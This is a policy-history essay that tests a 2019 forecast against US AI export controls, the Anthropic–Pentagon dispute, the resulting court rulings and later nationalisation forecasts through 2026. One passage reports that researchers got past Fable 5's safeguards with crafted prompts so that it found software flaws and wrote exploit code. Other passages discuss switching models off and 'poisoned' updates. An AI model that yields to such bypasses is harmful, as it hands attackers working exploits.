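Leung had expected AI firms to resist, and Nvidia did campaign against the rule. Anthropic, however, asked the government to keep the rule and tighten parts of it, and Nvidia publicly mocked Anthropic's accounts of chip smuggling. Firms took sides according to what they sold, since chip controls take customers from Nvidia and hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

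### Selling chips to China again

The second Trump administration first tightened the chip controls and then loosened them. In April 2025 it sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter saying that sales of the H20 to China now needed a licence too, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion. The Commerce Department has increasingly used these letters, which tell a particular exporter that certain sales need a licence, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15% of the revenue from the sales. By then Chinese regulators were discouraging their companies from buying the chip.

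On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, including the H200. The same day, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The H200 is better than both chips that the first letter stopped in 2022. A January 2026 rule set the terms for these sales, including a limit on quantities.

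Leung expected the government to become steadily more willing to restrict exports. For chips, that was true until the spring of 2025, after which the administration was willing to trade some control for money.

### What the chip controls achieved

The controls made advanced chips harder to get in China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company had never been short of money and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips. His statement is strong evidence because he had little reason to make American policy look effective.

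It is much less clear how many chips got through. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to tell whether enforcement was failing badly or working fairly well. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. On 3 December 2026, he told senators that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026).

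Chinese developers have still stayed close behind. At the end of 2026 their best models trailed the best public American ones by some months. The controls may have kept that gap open, but American companies also spend far more on computing, which might explain the gap on its own. Nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if their developers had been able to buy all the chips they wanted.

The chip controls have probably worked better than the old encryption rules, because a Chinese company that cannot buy an Nvidia chip cannot download a free copy instead. Still, they have delayed China more than they have stopped it, much as happened with satellites.

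### The order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations that protect important systems. The government then had to decide how to handle such models, and on 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

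Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order did not define the term any further. Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement in which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer would work with officials to choose those partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

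Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new AI models. This limits only what officials can do under that section, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have by law. Commerce could therefore restrict a model under the 2018 Act without relying on the order.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public.

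The company received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. that Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

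Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) collects press reports on why the government reacted so strongly. Politico reported that two senior officials told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the NSA had verified the method. Semafor reported that the government also suspected a China-linked group had gained access. Forecast International finds the Semafor report curious because the government would plausibly have told Anthropic, yet the company's statement did not mention it.

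The administration also blamed Anthropic's behaviour. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tested on the exploit code could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government has published no evidence against this account. If the account is right, foreign hackers could get from a Chinese model anything the order kept from them.

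On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

Anthropic made concessions during those 18 days. It added a filter that blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. It promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research.

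### Why the control was effective and still did little

Foreigners could not copy Fable 5 the way they could copy PGP. The model ran on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, so the company could withdraw it from the whole world in one evening.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the government's reversal showed how hard it was to sustain the restriction while comparable models were available elsewhere. The Cairo Review points out that such interventions also make open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive to foreign customers who worry that Washington might cut them off. Leung was therefore probably right that controls on AI software would have a limited effect, but for a different reason from the one she drew from encryption.

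The control also burdened Americans more than an export rule normally should, because Anthropic sold everyone the same product and could not separate its foreign users from the rest. Encryption exporters had faced a very similar problem in the 1990s.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce gave two legal grounds for the letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was the 2018 Act's section on emerging technologies, which allows interim controls. The November 2018 notice, which Leung called a first step towards AI export controls, came from the same section. So the government used that power on AI software nearly eight years later, much as she had foreseen.

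The other ground was a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. This regulation does not fit the letter well, because the order covered Canadians and Britons as well as Chinese and Russians. The government could reply that a spy can pose as a customer from anywhere, but it has not publicly explained why it chose such a broad order.

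An essay in the Harvard Law Review describes it as unsettled whether a company has exported anything when someone abroad prompts its model and gets a reply, while the model itself stays in the data centre. The best argument for the government's view is the rule on deemed exports, which already covers knowledge shared with foreigners inside the United States. A model that explains how to break into a computer may be doing much the same as an engineer who explains it. But the older rule concerns particular information that the exporter knows it is handing over, whereas the letter covered every question to the model, including harmless ones.

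According to a legal analysis in Lawfare, a website on national security law, the government's case was at least plausible on its face. An "is informed" letter also takes effect at once, without the public comment period a new rule would normally need. But in January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access to controlled chips under the export rules. The bill would have had little purpose if everyone agreed that existing law already covered such access.

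The government lifted the order before anyone had settled the question. It kept the option of trying again, as it had after the FBI's dispute with Apple.

### GPT-5.6 and the argument over licensing

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, news broke that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and opened a preview to around 20 organisations the next day, as *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

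On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. By then it had decided when two of the leading American developers could release their newest models, although the voluntary arrangement meant to govern such cases did not exist yet.

Critics with different politics have called the result a licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government's steps together created one, though no single step did. It says the government now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it, and that the government's treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatens every other developer. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, describes the June letter as the same mandatory preclearance that the order had disclaimed ten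 days earlier, with even less process.

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent support for the licensing argument. The Information reported that in November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

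The word "licensing" fits Anthropic's case best. The letter imposed a licence requirement in the ordinary legal sense, and because the company could not tell foreigners from Americans, in practice it needed an export licence even to serve Americans. OpenAI had no such legal duty. It could apparently have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, although the government had just forced a competitor's models offline and OpenAI had good reason to expect the same. For other developers, "approval under pressure" is more accurate than "licensing". The clearest test would be whether a company could release a powerful model over the government's objection and keep it on the market.

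The current arrangement is also worse for companies in some respects than a proper licensing system. After 1954, a power company that wanted a reactor could read the rules and apply. In late 2026, an AI developer cannot read the standard unless the government shows it the framework, and has no clear route of appeal. Anthropic, the firm the controls hurt most, says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It therefore objected mainly to how the government had used its power, a milder form of resistance than Leung expected.

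### Letters instead of laws

Leung expected the state to become more willing to use its power to make law. Congress provided the main legal basis for these controls in 2018, but the executive branch has made nearly all the decisions since. Commerce officials wrote the chip rules, a new administration dropped the rule on model weights, and the order against Anthropic required only a letter from one department.

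Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic action and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The 2018 Act sets up a process for several agencies to identify emerging technologies together, with public comment, but his answer implies that interim controls can come before that process.

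Members of Congress were mostly left to ask questions. In a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026), they called the action a significant new use of export powers that raised important questions for the whole industry. Even their account of its legal basis came from public reports and conversations with experts. Several senators later asked for information about the voluntary framework. Lawmakers have introduced bills on the government's power to restrict AI models, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

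The satellite controls, which Congress had written into law, lasted more than fifteen years. The rule on model weights lasted four months, and the order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. Officials can impose controls quickly by letter, but they can also trade those controls away or drop them when a company offers something in return. Leung's model could not have predicted this because it treats the state as one actor.

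### China's draft list

Leung built her model from American cases, but China has also used export controls on AI. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing for the sale of the video app TikTok, China added algorithms for personalised recommendations to its export control list. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters.

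According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), China's draft AI export rules would cover companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use those models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The rules would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance while the final list is pending.

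The Chinese draft is closer to the American rule of January 2025 than to the June letter. The draft and the rule would both have controlled where a model could be sent while leaving foreigners free to use it remotely. Only the letter treated the use of a model as an export.

China's choice supports Leung's prediction, because the two leading AI countries have both turned to export controls. This is weaker evidence than two unrelated cases would be, since Chinese officials have spent years dealing with American controls and may be copying them or retaliating. The draft may also restrict less than its list of 23 technologies suggests, because many of China's best models have public weights and the exemption for published technology would cover them.

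## How the predictions about military sales and researchers fared, 2018 to 2026

Leung also predicted that AI companies would divide over selling to the military, with less visible firms making up most of the willing sellers, and that AI researchers would lose influence over their employers. In 2019 many people expected the opposite of both predictions because of what had happened at Google the year before.

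### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven, its programme for analysing drone footage, in April 2017. On 6 March 2018 the technology site Gizmodo revealed that Google was one of the contractors. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen employees resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and days later Pichai published AI principles that ruled out weapons. That October Google cited the principles when it withdrew from the competition for a large Pentagon cloud contract.

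Leung thought Maven might be an anomaly, and the evidence supports this. Google gave up little revenue. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million, compared with company revenue of $137 billion in 2018, although managers had hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. The protest did not stop Maven. Anduril was working on it by 2019, and Palantir, a data analysis company that had long sold to the military and intelligence agencies, became a leading contractor. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion.

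### The best-known firms return

Google returned to Pentagon work in stages. In December 2022 it became one of four companies sharing a military cloud programme worth up to $9 billion. On 4 February 2025 it rewrote its AI principles, dropping the 2018 list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote in the accompanying post that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security.

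OpenAI had changed its policy on military use earlier. Until 10 January 2024 its usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The policy it published that day still prohibited using its services to develop weapons or harm people, but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA. In December 2024 it agreed to work with Anduril on defences against drones. In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains".

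The next month the Pentagon announced contracts with the same ceiling for Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Four frontier developers, including some of the best-known companies in the world, were now selling to the military. Leung correctly predicted that the industry would not refuse collectively, but was wrong about which firms would sell.

Money is a weak explanation for the change, since a $200 million ceiling is less than half a percent of what Alphabet spent on capital projects in one quarter of 2026. Hassabis and Manyika pointed instead to global competition for leadership in AI, which fits Leung's view that rivalry with China would push firms towards the state. But they were defending an unpopular decision and may have had other reasons, such as wanting good relations with a government that was writing their industry's rules.

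### The two limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic was also a willing seller. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company had obtained a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and supplied a special version, Claude Gov, to national security users. Its terms allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human deciding on each target.

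These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model once the military had it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

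Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought surveillance law was out of date because AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that legislators had not considered, so a clause that allowed everything lawful would give little protection.

The Pentagon held that elected officials and the military, not a supplier, should decide how to fight within the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, also said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. If he was right, a commander might have had to wait for a company's permission in an emergency. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy.

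Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

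### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began, and has to renew most of it every few years. Its best-known power lets the president require a company to accept defence orders and fill them before other customers' orders. In March 2020 President Trump used this power to order General Motors to accept contracts for ventilators. Other parts of the Act let the government finance new production and collect information from industry. President Biden's 2023 reporting rule for AI developers relied on the power to collect information, and Trump revoked the order behind the rule in January 2025.

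It is much less clear whether the government can use the Act to change a company's terms of sale. Commerce Department regulations let a company reject a priority order if the customer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that both exceptions applied, since the two limits had been in its military terms from the start. The government could have replied that it wanted the same model with one clause removed, so Anthropic would not have had to make anything new.

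An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would have gone further. It would have raised the question of whether the government can force a company to write software, which the FBI left open in 2016 when it dropped its attempt to make Apple do so to unlock a phone.

The Act originally let a president seize a company, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. President Truman didn't use it in April 1952, when steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War. Instead he relied on his own authority as president to order his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. Government lawyers described the Act's seizure procedure as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had acted unlawfully, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given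 him the power to seize the mills.

Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the steel case became the usual guide to presidential power. He wrote that a president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's approval and weakest when he acts against its wishes. A president who sends an AI company a priority order under the Act can claim Congress's approval, but one who simply takes over its offices and computers probably can't. An older provision in the military conscription law still allows the president to take possession of a plant that refuses certain military orders. Congress wrote it for factories, and nobody has tested it on a software company.

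### The supply-chain-risk label

Hegseth did not use the Act. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

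Hegseth formally applied the label in early March, relying on a law that Congress passed to protect military computer systems from sabotage by an "adversary". The Pentagon's 2012 instructions identified the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups. The law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, but not stop contractors from dealing with that supplier in unrelated work.

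Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures against it, including Hegseth's ban, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars because defence contractors and related customers would leave. In Leung's aerospace case, the government had influence because it bought so much from the industry. The government bought little from Anthropic, so Hegseth tried to use the purchasing power of every company that sold to the military.

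### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court in Washington.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Law behind the label | The military procurement law on sabotage | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
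| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the measures for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. Michael had warned in March that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could do neither, the government argued instead that the company might deliver a "poisoned" update. The government's lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models, which left only the claim that officials could not trust the company.

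Lin thought the officials' behaviour contradicted their fears. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before he declared it a danger. On 4 March, after the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "we are very close here".

The government has a partial answer on the first point, since the military can both depend on a supplier and distrust it. It has most to fear from an unreliable supplier that it cannot easily do without. That would be a reason to find a second supplier or argue about contract terms, but it does not make a company that refuses two uses a saboteur.

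Anthropic lost one claim, the one that rested on the 1952 steel case. It argued that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products, but Lin found it had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. The steel ruling protects companies much better against a president who takes their property than against one who stops buying from them.

The three judges in Washington were more willing to defer to the Pentagon. In April, while the country was at war, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtained AI, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic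 Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

If unpredictability is enough to justify the label, it could apply to any AI developer, since nobody can fully predict how AI models behave. Anthropic made a similar objection on 13 October, when it asked the full court to rehear the case and argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

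The Pentagon's best argument is about planning more than sabotage. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin said it was free to do and Amodei had offered to help with, but it doesn't justify cutting Anthropic off from contractors' unrelated work.

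By early December 2026 there was no sign that the full court had decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the full court is willing to step in, but not how often it declines to.

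Unless a higher court changes either result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. It cannot stop contractors from doing other business with Anthropic, and most other agencies cannot carry out Trump's order.

### How the firms divided

Leung predicted that some firms would refuse to sell to the military at all, but the division among frontier developers in 2026 was narrower. Anthropic wanted to sell, accepted most military uses and refused two. Even after the label, the government kept working with the company. In April, White House officials discussed its Mythos model with Amodei, and the press reported that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using the model.

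Leung also expected public opinion to hold back the most visible firms. But Google, probably the most visible of the four, removed its ban on weapons work, while Anthropic, which fewer consumers knew, kept its limits. The beliefs of each company's leaders seem to explain the difference better than visibility does, though four companies are too few to be sure.

### What employees could still do

Google's employees never repeated their success of 2018. In April 2024 some of them held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's $1.2 billion contract with the Israeli government, and Google fired about 50 people. The next month about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. Google kept the contracts and dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025.

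Microsoft's employees did somewhat better. In September 2025 the company cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Employees had protested for months, and the company had fired several of them. Microsoft credited the newspaper's reporting for its decision, so it is hard to tell how much the protests contributed.

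Employees have been most powerful when nearly all of them threatened to leave. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. This is strong evidence that AI companies cannot easily replace their staff, which gives employees an advantage that Leung thought might be only short-term. But the staff were defending their chief executive, and many of them expected to profit from a share sale that his dismissal had put in doubt. An ethical objection to a contract has never united a leading AI company's staff as much.

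Individual departures have changed much less. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, resigned and wrote that safety had come second to products. He moved to Anthropic, and OpenAI dissolved his team. Former employees did win one concession that month, when OpenAI stopped enforcing exit agreements that could have cost them their shares if they criticised the company.

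During the Pentagon dispute, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor, in the Washington case. This is a small sign of the organised research community that Leung listed as a possible exception to her forecast. The court ruled against Anthropic, and the brief did not stop OpenAI or Google from selling to the Pentagon.

Leung was mostly right that employees would lose influence over military sales. Part of the decline comes from measuring from 2018, an unusually successful year for them, though even that year they failed to change contracts at Amazon and Microsoft.

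### Publication and travel

Leung expected the state to limit what researchers could publish and where they could work. In the United States, companies have imposed most of the limits on publication, and no law requires AI researchers to submit papers for review. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and hardware, citing competition and safety. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months.

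The government has done more to restrict researchers and other workers. In May 2020 Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military, and by that September the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas. The chip rules of October 2022 stopped Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence. In June 2026 the order that took two Anthropic models offline covered the company's foreign employees. All three measures fit Leung's forecast, although officials imposed them without new legislation and soon lifted the June 2026 order.

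China has gone further on travel. According to press reports in early 2025, officials advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. If the reports are accurate, Leung's prediction about researchers' movements has come closest to being true in China, which her model did not cover.

### Researchers who run companies

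Some researchers gained influence by becoming executives. Amodei led research at OpenAI before he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021. He made his technical judgement that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons the basis of a contract term. He also put his case to the defence secretary in person, whereas Leo Szilard could not get a petition to President Truman in 1945. The secretary nonetheless gave Amodei a three-day ultimatum.

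When Demis Hassabis and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, they reportedly obtained a promise that Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. In 2025 he helped write the post that explained why Google was abandoning its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

Leung's forecast was about researchers' influence over the companies that employ them. She names Hassabis among the AI researchers who signed the Asilomar AI Principles, a 2017 statement on developing AI safely, so her forecast seems to cover founders like him, and they are evidence against it. It has held up better for the much larger number of researchers who do not run the companies they work for.

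### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

The newest case concerns secrecy and raises a problem the NSA first faced in the 1970s. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement reporting that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the affected systems and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

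The weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. On 2 December the NSA had urged a faster move to those standards. Both companies now plan to finish moving in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the government and the companies as coordinating to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

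This arrangement is close to what Admiral Inman wanted from academic cryptographers in the late 1970s, and it resembles the voluntary review of papers that Leung listed among the softer limits she expected for AI researchers. But in the 1980s cryptographers decided for themselves whether to send the NSA a paper that was awaiting publication in a journal. In 2026 two companies decided for their researchers, and they have announced no date for publishing the methods.

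There are good reasons for the delay. Researchers who find a security flaw normally give the people who must fix it time before they publish, and replacing cryptography across the internet takes years. The companies also argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This supports doing the research but leaves open who should learn the results.

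Secrecy also benefits the state in a way the companies don't discuss. Part of the NSA's job is to read foreign messages, so a weakness known only to it and two companies could be useful. Because the companies have not published the dates, outsiders can't tell how long only those three knew. The NSA's public call to replace the older systems suggests that it gave more weight to defence, at least by December.

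The 2026 findings may be easier to keep secret than Ralph Merkle's 1989 paper on ciphers, which the NSA could not keep off the internet, because they came from models that only the two companies' staff can use. Both companies also say they are strengthening safeguards so that their models do not help anyone develop such attacks. These protections will weaken as other developers' models improve, and the companies point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

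## Forecasts of nationalisation since 2024 and the record so far

Leung's 2019 predictions covered export rules, military sales and researchers, but not a government takeover of AI companies. From 2024, several writers predicted a takeover or argued that the government would gain most of the same control without buying the companies. By early December 2026, no government had nationalised a frontier developer, but American officials had spent part of the year discussing whether to own shares in one.

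### The forecasts

The most specific forecast came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in a June 2024 series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 there would be some form of government project to build AI more capable than people, similar to the project that built the atomic bomb. He thought officials would be slow to realise what was happening and then act fast, as they had with COVID-19 in early 2020. A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, and the project would answer to the president.

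Aschenbrenner did not think the government had to buy the companies. It might work with them as the Pentagon works with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, or bring AI developers and cloud companies into a joint venture. Citing nuclear history, he also warned that AI companies were carelessly guarding secrets as valuable as Enrico Fermi's unpublished graphite measurement.

In August 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, forecast *soft nationalisation*, a gradual increase in government control over AI. They expected officials to combine milder measures as their security worries grew and to turn to full ownership only as a last resort. They thought a new Manhattan Project unlikely because private investors had put more than $1 trillion into the industry and several leading developers were divisions of companies worth over $1 trillion each. A government that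 wanted only Google's AI laboratory, for example, would have to separate it from a business that depended on it. Cheng and Katzke listed 13 sets of measures, which they called levers.

| Lever | Mildest option | Strongest option |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Regular data on a developer's operations | Officials stationed permanently inside the company |
| Management | Government advisers to the leadership | Government choice of top executives |
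| Joint projects | One-off contracts | Merging laboratories into a federal agency |
| Limits on development | Reports on large training runs | A ban on research above a set scale |
| Limits on customers | Disclosure of major customers | A government agency as the only seller |
| Limits on use | Reports on how customers use models | A government agency that decides every use |
| Limits on computing | Reports on computing resources | State ownership of computing clusters |
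| Personnel | Security clearances | Government employment of key staff |
| Research and information | Classifying some research | State ownership of inventions |
| Cybersecurity | Reports of security breaches | Compulsory outside audits |
| Containment | Testing models in isolation | A federal power to switch a model off |
| Shareholding | A minority stake | A full buyout |
| Profits and tax | Limits on moving profits abroad | Caps on investors' returns |

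Cheng and Katzke's precedents come from many industries and include the inspectors who work full-time at nuclear power stations, the War Industries Board of the First World War and the 2009 rescue of General Motors. One of their invented scenarios does end in a full takeover. In 2035 a biotechnology start-up finds an AI technique that makes it easy to design viruses aimed at particular ethnic groups, so the government buys the company and bans similar private research. Their strongest objection to a takeover, its cost, hardly applies here because a start-up is cheap to buy.

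Some readers objected that contracts and reporting rules are ordinary regulation and that "soft nationalisation" was a misleading name for them, and Cheng and Katzke agreed. This matters for testing their forecast, because if every contract counted, almost anything the government did about AI would confirm it.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed that Congress set up a "Manhattan Project-like" AI programme. Congress would have given the executive branch money and long-term authority to sign contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would have given the industry its highest priority for scarce supplies. The companies would have kept their owners, so the programme was less like the Manhattan Project than its name suggests. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission offered little evidence that China was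 taking part in the race it wanted the United States to win.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, combines the two kinds of forecast. In the scenario, Chinese spies steal the leading American company's best model in early 2027, and the White House responds by increasing its control over the company. Officials later join the committee that oversees the company's most powerful systems and draw up plans to take computers from its competitors, but the company stays private throughout.

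### The argument for a takeover

Aschenbrenner starts from military value, arguing that no government would want a private company to decide what happened to an AI system that could disable an enemy's defences. The Cairo Review cites reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, which supports a weaker version of this premise. But a technology's military value does not explain why a government would want to own its maker. The US military buys its fighter aircraft and most of its missiles from private companies.

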